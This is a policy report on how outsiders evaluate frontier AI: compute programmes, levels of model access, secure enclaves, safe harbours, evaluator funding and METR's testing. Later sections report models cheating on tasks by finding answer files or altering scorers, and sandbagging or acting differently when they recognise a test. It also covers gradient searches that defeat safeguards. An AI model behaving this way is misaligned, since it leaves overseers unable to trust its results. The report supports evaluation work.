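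Donated resources cost taxpayers little, but donors can stop providing them. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Nvidia as "On Pause". Donors also sit on the committee that matches projects to resources. Applicants can ask to keep their proposals hidden from non-government partners only if they request government-funded resources alone. A researcher who wants donated credits from OpenAI or Anthropic to look for faults in their models must therefore let the companies see her plan. This gives her a reason to choose a less awkward project, even if a donor would not block the one she had planned.

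### How firmly the programmes are established

| Programme | Size | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (United States) | About 5,000 H100s' worth in 2025; $35 million over five years for a coordinating centre | NSF programme; a House committee has passed a bill to put it in law |
| AIRR (United Kingdom) | 5,448 chips in Isambard-AI, plus Zenith; over £350 million on the clusters by 2030 | Government programme |
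| CalCompute (California) | No machines yet | State law provides for a plan |
| EuroHPC (European Union) | About €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 | EU joint undertaking |
| IndiaAI vouchers (India) | At an early stage in 2025 | Part of a government mission |

NSF says NAIRR has supported over 800 research projects since 2024. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making it a permanent part of its research infrastructure, GovExec (2026) reports. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run a new operations centre for it (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The centre's $35 million, or $7 million a year, pays for coordination, a user portal and training. Many more chips would have to be funded from other budgets or provided by donors.

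NAIRR still depends on decisions that a later administration could reverse. President Biden launched the pilot through an executive order, and it kept operating after President Trump revoked the order, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. The CREATE AI Act would establish NAIRR in law. The House version has passed committee, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026), and a bipartisan group of four senators reintroduced a Senate version in 2026.

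California's 2025 act on frontier AI, SB 53, provides for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, which does not yet exist. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, even the consortium depended on an appropriation. The consortium has to report by 1 January 2027 on the state's existing computing platforms and on what CalCompute would cost to build and maintain. It was still preparing a statewide assessment in December 2026, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* describes discussions at the University of California and the state's community colleges about more AI computing of their own.

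### The share for safety research

None of these programmes appears to publish a reserved share of computing time for safety research or for evaluation by outsiders. The University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024) lists "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy" among NAIRR's priorities that year. By January 2026 the nearest entry was "AI interpretability, security and trust", alongside methods for scientific discovery. The new wording probably excludes little, since Dahan and colleagues list testing existing models for capabilities, security and trust as a suitable use. But safety projects compete with medical imaging and climate models for the same computing hours.

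The six priorities in the British open access call ranged from fusion energy to medical research and did not include safety. A safety project could perhaps qualify under "AI for scientific discovery", which covers new algorithms. The Gateway guide is more explicit about safety-related work and mentions algorithms that resist attack or detect bias. The closest thing to reserving capacity for safety work appears in slides from STFC (2024), a British research council, which list the government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) among the bodies with access to Isambard capacity, without giving an amount. Any such share would serve a state evaluator and would not help university researchers or non-profits.

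The State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* gives CalCompute's legal purpose as advancing AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". That purpose could support reserving computing power, but does not require it.

### Where a grant falls short

Research seldom fits the length of a grant. If an experiment in the second month of a three-month project is faulty, there may be no time to repeat it. The longer awards suit a single study better than they suit evaluators, who have to test each important model as it comes out. Evaluators cannot plan that work if they have to apply again, and perhaps enter another lottery, every few months.

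She may also have to wait. A NAIRR applicant who hears back after three months and needs three weeks to set up starts almost four months after applying. By then, the model she meant to study may have a successor. In Britain, the Sovereign AI Fund, a government fund that offers start-ups time on AIRR, received over 200 applications in three months for a total of more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI could supply at most 47.7 million GPU-hours in a year, with every chip running non-stop. The applications may overstate demand, because applicants who expect a cut may ask for more than they need, but universities and other users were also competing for the same machines. The government has promised to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030.

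Many projects also need an engineer. Fully retraining a model of 70 billion parameters takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 1.1 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the job needs at least 14 chips, and someone has to divide the model among them and recover the run when one fails. A grant of 10,000 chip-hours would last 26 days on 16 chips, and a week of debugging while they sat idle would waste about a quarter of it. The Gateway route provides no money to hire an engineer. In the cloud pilot, the Hartree Centre, a public computing centre, supplied software engineers to projects that needed them. NAIRR's suppliers offer varying amounts of help, but its reviewers also weigh the applicants' experience, which favours teams that already have engineers.

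More computing power would not give outside researchers the weights of a closed model. Donated credits from a developer let them send more questions to its model, but not examine its internal workings. The CREATE AI Act would add "structured access to AI models" to NAIRR's resources, though how much access researchers would get depends on terms that developers would have to accept.

### Who gains from the subsidy

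One objection to public compute is that it funds the AI progress it is supposed to help outsiders check. The British programme gives some grounds for this, since Sovereign AI lists frontier models first among the things applicants are building, and the government presents AIRR mainly as a means to growth and scientific discovery. An award worth 1/1,400 of an old frontier model's training compute is too small to speed up the frontier much through large training runs, but a team could use it to discover a more efficient training method on a small model, which others could then use at scale.

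Nagar and Eaves offer a better reply. They argue that universities and non-profits need public help with computing because the knowledge they produce is a public good. This supports giving computing hours to a safety researcher whose results everyone can use. It is a much weaker argument for giving them to a start-up with a commercial product, which can often raise private money, as Nagar and Eaves acknowledge for the United States. The argument is therefore a reason to be selective about who gets the hours.

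Davies and Vipra warn that vouchers may simply subsidise large, established technology companies, some of which also develop frontier models. Public ownership reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Isambard-AI, for example, runs on Nvidia chips, and Davies and Vipra see a risk of entrenching monopolies there too. They recommend keeping industry lobbying out of public compute strategies, exploring conditions on users' access, and taking separate measures against market concentration. For a small programme, a voucher that works with several competing providers may still be better value than a new data centre. Public machines have an advantage for research on the suppliers' own models, because the company under study has no say in who gets computing time.

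Reserving a small share of computing time for safety research and evaluation would answer part of the objection about capabilities and leave most of the time for other work. Five per cent of the 8 million GPU-hours in the British open access call would have funded forty awards of 10,000 GPU-hours. Reviewers would have to decide which projects counted, and applicants would have a reason to relabel ordinary work as safety research. Reviewers could ask what applicants expected to learn about a model's dangers or safeguards, and whether other people could use the results.

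## How outsiders get access to closed models

A researcher with computing time can study any model whose weights are public. To check a claim about a closed model, such as that it won't help an amateur break into a hospital's network, she depends on what the developer lets her see and do. This can range from the chat window every customer uses to the model's weights and the company's internal records.

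### What each level shows and exposes

An outsider can use the *public interface* to send requests to the released model and read its replies, either in a chat window or through an application programming interface (API), which lets her software send requests automatically. She learns how the product behaves for ordinary customers, and the developer exposes nothing that a paying attacker could not already see. But when the model refuses a request, she cannot tell whether it lacks the skill or a safeguard stopped it. She also cannot test the model before the public can use it.

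A developer can also offer an *interface with the safeguards removed*. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to do this before release. The developer can switch off the filters that screen requests and answers, or supply a "helpful-only" version that it has not trained to refuse. It can also show the evaluator the model's written reasoning. The evaluator can then find out how much the model would help with a break-in if someone got round its safeguards. However, she, or someone who steals her login, could use the unguarded version for a real attack.

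*Fine-tuning* is further training on a small set of new examples. The evaluator might fine-tune the model on a few hundred hacking exercises to look for skills that safety training has hidden but not removed. This test matters most if customers can also fine-tune the model, or if its weights might leak. The evaluator's training examples and notes on what worked would be valuable to an attacker.

*Intermediate checkpoints* are copies of the model that the developer saved during training. The evaluator can run the same test on each one to see when the hacking skill appeared, and whether a later stage of training removed it or only taught the model to refuse. Checkpoints reveal something about the developer's training methods, and early ones may have no safeguards.

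*Weights and activations* let an outside researcher study the model from the inside. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it handles a request, and she can use them to check whether the model internally distinguishes a disguised request from an innocent one. With the weights she can also compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. Software can use gradients to search for wordings that defeat the safeguards. This level of access carries the most risk, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

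The *surrounding documents* include training data, source code, internal test results and descriptions of safeguards. They can show whether test questions were in the training data, or whether the company's own tests contradicted what it published. They also contain trade secrets, and training data can expose the developer to copyright claims. A developer can more easily provide a formal statement instead. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once used one to assure METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

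Researchers use the labels black-box, grey-box and white-box for these levels, but not consistently. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning as grey-box access, while earlier work treats it as close to white-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts fine-tuning under "outside-the-box" access, along with helpful-only models and documents. Readers therefore learn little about what an evaluator could do from a system card that describes the access only as "grey-box".

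### Whether black-box access is enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that querying a model and reading its answers cannot by itself support strong claims of safety. One reason is the number of possible inputs. Suppose one disguised request in 10,000 gets usable break-in instructions. An evaluator who sends 1,000 such requests has only about a 10 per cent chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing even one failure, and would need to send about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance. If users send a million, about 100 will get the instructions.

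Black-box tests also cover the model and its filters together, so the evaluator can't tell which of them failed. A developer that knows the test questions can correct those answers and leave the underlying flaw in place. A language model's explanation of its own decision often does not match how the model reached that decision.

Access to a model's internals gives testers a different kind of evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to pander to users. A black-box tester can ask questions as a conservative and as a liberal and compare the answers, but her results cover only the questions she asked. With access to the model's internal activations, she could train a classifier to detect the user's politics from them. If no classifier could do this, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to the user's politics.

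Parts of the argument were weaker in 2024 than the title suggests. Gradient-based searches work best on image models, because text cannot change in tiny steps. Methods for interpreting activations were imperfect and still are. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using open models, then tried them on the closed ones. This shows that white-box methods are powerful, but also that an outsider can sometimes benefit from them without white-box access to the model she is testing.

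*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum for an audit, because queries show how the actual system behaves, work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to run queries, so the two positions are compatible, but they still disagree about which claims require deeper access. Black-box tests can establish that a model fails in some way, but are poor evidence that it never does.

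Later work gave the case for deeper access more experimental support. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments on open-weight models in which tampering with a model's internals revealed dangerous capabilities that ordinary prompting had missed. They also treat information and time as forms of access separate from access to the model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI regards at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, evaluators can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

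Charnock and colleagues combine access and information into three *Access Levels* (ALs), which are distinct from the AI Assurance Levels proposed for audits.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

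The developer may not know how large the jump in capability is until the evaluation is done. Starting at AL1 and giving deeper access only after a worrying result would save effort, but could miss the hidden skills that deeper access is meant to find.

### Access without taking the model away

*Structured access* lets outsiders run approved work on a model through a controlled interface or at a controlled site, while the developer or a third party keeps the model. The simplest version is an API with extra functions. Casper and colleagues use the term *de facto white-box* access when an interface lets an auditor run any analysis on the model's internals but not copy its weights.

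In another version, the developer gives the auditor a mock model and mock data, which she uses to write and debug her analysis code. She then submits the code, and the developer runs it on the real model and returns the results. She can also work in a secure room on the developer's premises, with full access to the model. Inspectors in other industries already work on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites.

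All these arrangements protect the developer much better than the evaluator. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that a developer which hosts the model can record every test question, and that the mock-model scheme requires the developer to read the auditor's code in advance. Test questions lose their value if they reach the training data, and questions about weapons or hacking may be dangerous in themselves. The developer also usually knows when a test is taking place, so it could cheat without the kind of software that let Volkswagen's cars recognise and pass emissions tests.

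Bucknall and colleagues describe a privacy problem that arises when an evaluator requires information that the model's owner wants to keep private. The problem is mutual if the owner also requires information that the evaluator wants to keep private, for example as proof that she is following the agreed rules.

### A protected evaluation, step by step

*Double Blind Evals* (2026) calls this the "dual confidentiality dilemma". One solution uses a *trusted execution environment*, or secure enclave, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes as a processor feature that shields one computation from everything else on the machine. Suppose an evaluator has 500 secret hacking tasks and a developer has a secret model. The evaluation could go as follows.

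1. Both sides read and approve a short program that will run and score the tests. It contains neither the tasks nor the weights. They also agree what may come out, say ten scores.
2. A computer loads the program into an enclave, and the chip issues an *attestation*, a signed statement that includes a digital fingerprint of the program. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the program it approved.
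3. The developer sends its weights and the evaluator sends her tasks, each encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The program decrypts both, gives the tasks to the model and scores the answers.
5. The ten scores leave the enclave, which then erases everything else.

Ten scores take up less than a kilobyte, which is too small to smuggle out the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, since those take up about 140 gigabytes. But the developer could load a safer model than the one it sells. The enclave can report a fingerprint of the weights, which prevents this if someone checks it against the version that customers use. Scores alone are also hard to interpret. If the model fails a task unexpectedly, the evaluator will want to read its answer, so the two sides have to agree beforehand whether to allow this.

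OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried the method with Anthropic and the UK institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it covered only benchmark tests and disclosed the model's architecture to the evaluator. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* claims a further success for the group's own software. These trials are evidence that the method can work, but not that developers use it routinely.

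Enclaves are already used commercially to protect customers' prompts and models' weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Microsoft's cloud service can run a language model in an enclave, with an attestation that anyone can check. Much of the technology for evaluations therefore exists, but it still has to cover the whole process. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists encrypting prompts, protecting weights in the accelerator's memory, isolating the computation from the host machine, and encrypting outputs until they reach the right person.

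| Technique | Whose secrets it protects | Main cost or limit | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| API with extra functions | The developer's | The developer can watch the tests; detailed outputs may leak the design | Common for queries, rare for internals |
| Code tested on a mock model | The developer's | The developer reads the code first | Mostly proposals |
| Secure room on site | The developer's | Travel and supervision | Routine elsewhere, recent in AI |
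| Secure enclave | Both sides' | Special hardware and set-up; trust in the chip maker | Pilots |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer's, in current proposals | Heavy computation for large models | Research |

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows cryptographically that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing the private data it used. It does not require trust in a chip maker, but remains impractical for frontier models. Enclaves add much less overhead. A survey, *Confidential Computing for Cloud Security* (2025), records about 14 per cent extra delay for one design that spans a rack of machines. Development and staff probably cost more than the extra computing time. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation* reproduces the record of a two-year, $10.9 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, for OpenMined's work on enclaves for frontier evaluations.

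### Programmes for researchers

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, examined six developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection). Four of them let researchers apply for free or cheaper use of their APIs. Applications took about four weeks at Anthropic and four to six at OpenAI. The developers chose the projects, and their criteria were somewhat unclear. None offered access to its training data or information about how people used its models.

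OpenAI donated $1.25 million of model credits to NAIRR for research on safety, evaluation and social effects, while Anthropic's donated credits were not for research on model safety. Many developers also changed models or filters without saying so clearly, so other researchers could not repeat an experiment. Google was an exception because it offered stable versions of Gemini and announced in advance when each would be withdrawn.

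By late 2026 a few invited organisations had far deeper access. Anthropic was developing three tiers of access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. The highest tier gives METR access similar to an employee's. According to ITPro, OpenAI's four assessors may receive checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the evaluation. The terms differ between assessors.

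For academics outside these agreements, OpenAI's 2026 programme offers free use of its models for scientific work. The programme was to start with 10,000 participants and grow to 100,000 through 2027, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers*. Free use may be very helpful to a chemist, but it does not give a safety researcher a checkpoint, a view of the activations or a model without safeguards. Since 2024, access has therefore improved mainly for organisations that developers select, not for researchers who choose their own questions.

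### Safe harbours

A researcher who tests a model through an ordinary account risks having the account closed. To test whether the model will help with a break-in, she has to ask it for that help, which violates the terms of use, and the developer cannot easily tell her from a criminal. Midjourney, for example, closed several accounts of researchers who were testing whether its image model reproduced copyrighted material, and gave no refund.

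In March 2024 a group of researchers published an open letter asking developers for a safe harbour. 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell'AI* describes its request for legal protection from lawsuits and technical protection that would keep researchers' accounts open. Keeping an account open may matter more to researchers whose other work depends on it.

In August 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen found explicit safe harbours at only two of the six developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. These covered *security* research, such as finding a bug that exposed other customers' conversations. It was unclear whether any developer protected *safety* research, such as getting a model to write hacking instructions.

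The main legal risk in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits for unauthorised access to computers. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people entitled to access information do not break this law merely by using that access for an improper purpose. On this reading, a researcher who sends forbidden prompts from a valid account has arguably only broken a contract. Her legal risk is probably greater if she opens another account after the developer bans her. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the act, but companies can still sue.

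Copyright law adds a further risk because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing technical protections. Researchers petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI, but the Copyright Office recommended against one in October 2024. In the EU, member states must criminalise attacks on information systems, and the Cyber Resilience Act only encourages them to adopt guidelines against prosecuting security researchers. A developer's safe harbour does not bind prosecutors or other companies, but it would remove the threat of legal action by the developer, the party most likely to act.

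### The developers' objections

Developers have good reason to fear leaks. Even modest access can reveal something about a model's design. In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers, *x*, by a fixed table *W* to give a score to every token in its vocabulary:

*scores* = *Wx*.

A model's vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but its lists of token scores vary in at most *h* independent ways, where *h* is the model's width. An outsider who collects more than *h* complete lists can count those ways and so learn the width. The scores are also useful to evaluators, because they give the probability of an answer directly. Without them, an evaluator who asks a question 25 times, when the model answers it correctly 60 per cent of the time, gets an estimate with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The gain is smaller for models that reason at length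 before answering. Bucknall and colleagues think contracts could plausibly control the leak of information about the model.

The danger from stolen weights is much greater, but outsiders can work through a well-designed API or in a secure room without the weights leaving the developer's servers. Designing such an API is still an unsolved problem, because some combinations of internal data would let an outsider reconstruct the weights. For work that needs the deepest access, a secure room is probably safer for now.

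Trade secrets are harder to separate from safety information. Reuters reports disputes over information that developers consider crucial intellectual property and evaluators consider relevant to risk. Even METR's access at Anthropic excludes the model's architecture. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge between them. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the greater risk, because developers regularly recruit researchers from one another. Confidentiality agreements, expiring accounts and access limited to what each task requires would reduce the risk.

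Outside access takes work, because somebody has to prepare it, answer questions and supervise, often shortly before a release. A model may also change during a 20-day evaluation, so that the results no longer describe the version on sale. A single liaison and standard terms would save some of the effort. OpenAI responded to criticism of its limits on assessors by saying that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, as quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The lack of standards reasonably explains why early arrangements are uneven, but it is a poor reason for each developer to keep writing its own.

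### Who could act as broker

Harrington and Vermeulen recommend that policymakers create an independently mediated access programme. Bucknall and colleagues similarly suggest a neutral intermediary that sees both sides' information and tells each only what it needs to know. Such an access broker would serve many researchers and several developers. It would choose projects, check researchers, set terms and host the work.

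The UK's AI Security Institute has the security and expertise to broker outside researchers' access to closed models. In 2024, developers were reluctant to let it test models before release, partly because they feared setting a precedent for other countries. By 2026 it was the only non-American body allowed to assess Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release, according to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*. But the institute tests models for one government, and as a broker it would have to admit researchers whose questions that government did not choose.

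American bodies fill parts of this role. NIST, the federal standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners, although its aim is to inform voluntary standards. In February 2025, NIST's AI Safety Institute authorised Scale AI to test models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that developers could have a model tested once and choose whether to share the results with institutes around the world. This made testing easier for developers but gave other researchers no access. Scale AI's main business was selling training data to AI companies, and Meta bought a large stake in it later that year.

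NAIRR is perhaps the closest thing to a broker, because it distributes several companies' model credits to researchers who choose their own projects. But it serves researchers at American organisations, depends on donations and offers little beyond ordinary use of the models. The structured access in the CREATE AI Act would go further if developers agreed to provide it.

Developers don't have to accept any of these bodies as a broker, and a developer can get some of the credit for openness by inviting assessors on its own terms. A broker would also hold several rivals' secrets, so a single breach could harm all of them. The broker could reduce that risk by starting with services that require few secrets. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each model version an identifier that reveals nothing about its design, so that outsiders could confirm that the version tested is the one on sale.

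## How outside evaluation works and what follows from it

An evaluator with access to a model still has to produce a result that other people can use. METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful example because METR (2026) published both the terms it worked under and its findings.

### From contract to publication

METR did the work under a standard non-disclosure agreement. It received sensitive information, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff required the right to review and approve its post about the evaluation. METR also restricts information internally, using six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers on a project know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This guards against leaks but limits how many colleagues can check the work before it is published.

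OpenAI gave METR API access to the final version of the model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw *chain of thought*, the written reasoning the model produces before it answers. OpenAI also provided a set-up guide for Codex, its coding agent, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire from an earlier METR pilot, but it did not share the model's weights. Time can be limited too, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes the deadlines companies set for outside evaluators as "razor-thin".

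The next step is to design the test. METR used its Time Horizon suite, a collection of software tasks of different lengths. Tasks like these require a *harness*, the software that gives a model tools, passes back the results and lets it keep working. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and simply prompted them as a user would. A model that can run code and correct its own mistakes for hours may look much weaker in such a test than it is. A poor harness can also make a model look weaker, so evaluators have good reason to want the developer's set-up guide, even though it makes them partly dependent on the company for a fair test. Tests of safeguards have a similar weakness. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*,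 Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

The evaluator then runs the model on each task, usually several times because its output varies, and a program scores the attempts. Someone also has to read the records of the attempts, because scores can be misleading. A model can fail a task it could have done because the harness crashed, or pass one without doing it by finding the answer file or altering the scoring program.

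A score needs a baseline, and METR's baseline is the time that skilled people take over the same tasks. If a task takes a person time *t*, METR's method in effect models the chance that the AI system completes it as

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The *time horizon* *h* is the task length at which the chance is one half.

METR found that its measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. As a made-up example, suppose that on four-hour tasks a model succeeds honestly in 50 per cent of attempts, cheats in 20 per cent and fails in 30 per cent, and that *b* is 1. Counting cheating as failure gives a horizon of 4 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating raises the success rate to 62.5 per cent and the horizon to 6.7 hours. Counting cheating as success gives 9.3 hours. All three figures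 come from the same runs, and a reader who sees only one cannot tell which choice produced it.

Most evaluators let the developer comment before they publish. Comments may correct mistakes, but a developer that must also approve the text can demand other changes. By contrast, readers can judge developers' objections to tests by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for the US Congress, because the exchange is public. In spring 2026, GAO investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and got usable information for planning an attack from each in under 12 hours, as reported in MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The companies sent written responses. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the tests captured a single point in time. When OpenAI asked where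 details in the plans had come from, GAO pointed to its methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had supplied usable information.

Evaluators of non-public models have sometimes won similar freedom. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) shared non-public information for METR's Frontier Risk Report without requiring approval of the text, though METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission. The paper recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter and a guarantee that developers cannot block findings. It also considers an exit clause, which might persuade a hesitant developer to take part but would let it keep adverse findings from being published at all. Evaluators set up the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on shared standards. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026),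 the forum's proposed minimum conditions for independent work cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside.

### The bodies that do the testing

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is meant to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier AI systems are. It began building its evaluation team in November 2023, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls the team one of the largest in the world. In 2025 AISI reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, replaced the US AI Safety Institute in 2025. Congress had allowed the earlier institute up to $10 million in 2024. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly.

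Neither institute can legally require a developer to hand over a model. CAISI relies on agreements, and in May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for pre-release testing and joint research. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, called this a striking turn for an administration that had promised light-touch regulation. The agreements give the government an earlier look at new models, but a company that signs one can still dispute what it covers.

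Non-profits have even less to bargain with. METR focuses on autonomous capabilities and the risk that people lose control of AI systems. The other main groups listed in *Frontier AI Auditing* include Apollo Research for tests of deception, Transluce for white-box methods and SecureBio for biological risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that all the main organisations doing this work are in the United States or the United Kingdom, perhaps because developers elsewhere seldom use outside evaluators.

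| Body | Task | Money | How it gets access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Inform governments about frontier AI | £66 million a year (2025 figure) | Voluntary arrangements with developers |
| CAISI | Test models for the US government and develop voluntary standards | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| METR | Assess autonomous capabilities and loss of control | Donations | Arrangements with each developer, or public weights |

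METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them and without any company on the other three, which cover open-weight Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. METR can therefore publish on some models without permission, but it has nearly always worked with the company on the closed American models that worry people most.

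The outside bodies also cover some kinds of harm more than others. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared 186 reports that developers released with their models against 248 outside evaluations, on subjects such as bias, privacy, labour and environmental cost. It found that developers' own reporting on these subjects was sparse and often superficial, and that their reporting on environmental impact was declining. Outsiders can test a public model for bias with ordinary access, but they cannot measure how much electricity a company used to train it.

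### Where the money comes from

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary map from 2026, gives the best overall picture of the funding. It lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards and traces each to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68 per cent were internal, which leaves about 166 from outside, or roughly two per system card.

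Several developers use the same outside evaluators, and some developers fund an organisation that helps to evaluate them. The evaluators' funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The study found that this funding was significantly more concentrated than random allocation would produce. If one of those funders changes its priorities, several evaluators could lose income at once, and developers would lose outside checks that they cite.

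The map is weaker as a measure of how much testing happens. Developers choose which evaluations to mention in their system cards, and the map counts a short exercise the same as a month's work. Outside studies that appear after a model's release may never be added to its card. The map also includes only the funding links that evaluators and funders disclose. A link points to a possible conflict of interest but is not evidence that the funder altered a result.

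Evaluators disclose their ties to developers in varying detail. Epoch AI publishes a list of its clients that includes OpenAI, for which it developed the FrontierMath benchmark, and Google DeepMind, for which it has evaluated models. The list may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. METR runs on donations and refuses payment for its evaluations, but it accepts free model access and tokens (prepaid use of the models) from developers. METR runs models on long tasks, so its next evaluation would cost more if a developer stopped providing tokens. In December 2026 Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI security, launched a public tracker that compares models on 17 safety benchmarks. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and controls the findings, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan also developed 12 new benchmarks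 with Nvidia, whose open model did worst on the tracker's test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in content. That result is some evidence of Gray Swan's independence, but readers should still know about the partnership.

Esposito and Zhang recommend that governments fund frontier test suites as they fund other scientific measurement, through institutes legally protected from the companies they test. Public funding would suit the tests because they are a public good. But the government that pays can also decide which risks matter, so the evaluator would not be fully independent. In February 2025, for example, the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name.

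### Tests that stop working

Even a well-funded evaluator has trouble producing results that can be compared from one year to the next. In January 2026 METR changed the tasks in its suite and re-estimated the time horizons of models it had already measured. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it would fail half the time. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, according to METR (2026). The revision also cut METR's estimate of how long time horizons have taken to double since 2024, from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. It published both sets of figures, so readers could see how far the choice of tasks affected the trend. Estimates are least reliable when a model passes nearly everything in the suite, because its time horizon then lies beyond the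 longest tasks and has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve.

Models may also behave differently when tested. A model with *evaluation awareness* can tell a test from real use. It may underperform on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call *sandbagging*, or act more cooperatively than it otherwise would. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, work by OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic shows that frontier models can already tell the difference with high reliability, and that some of them reason about how to respond strategically.

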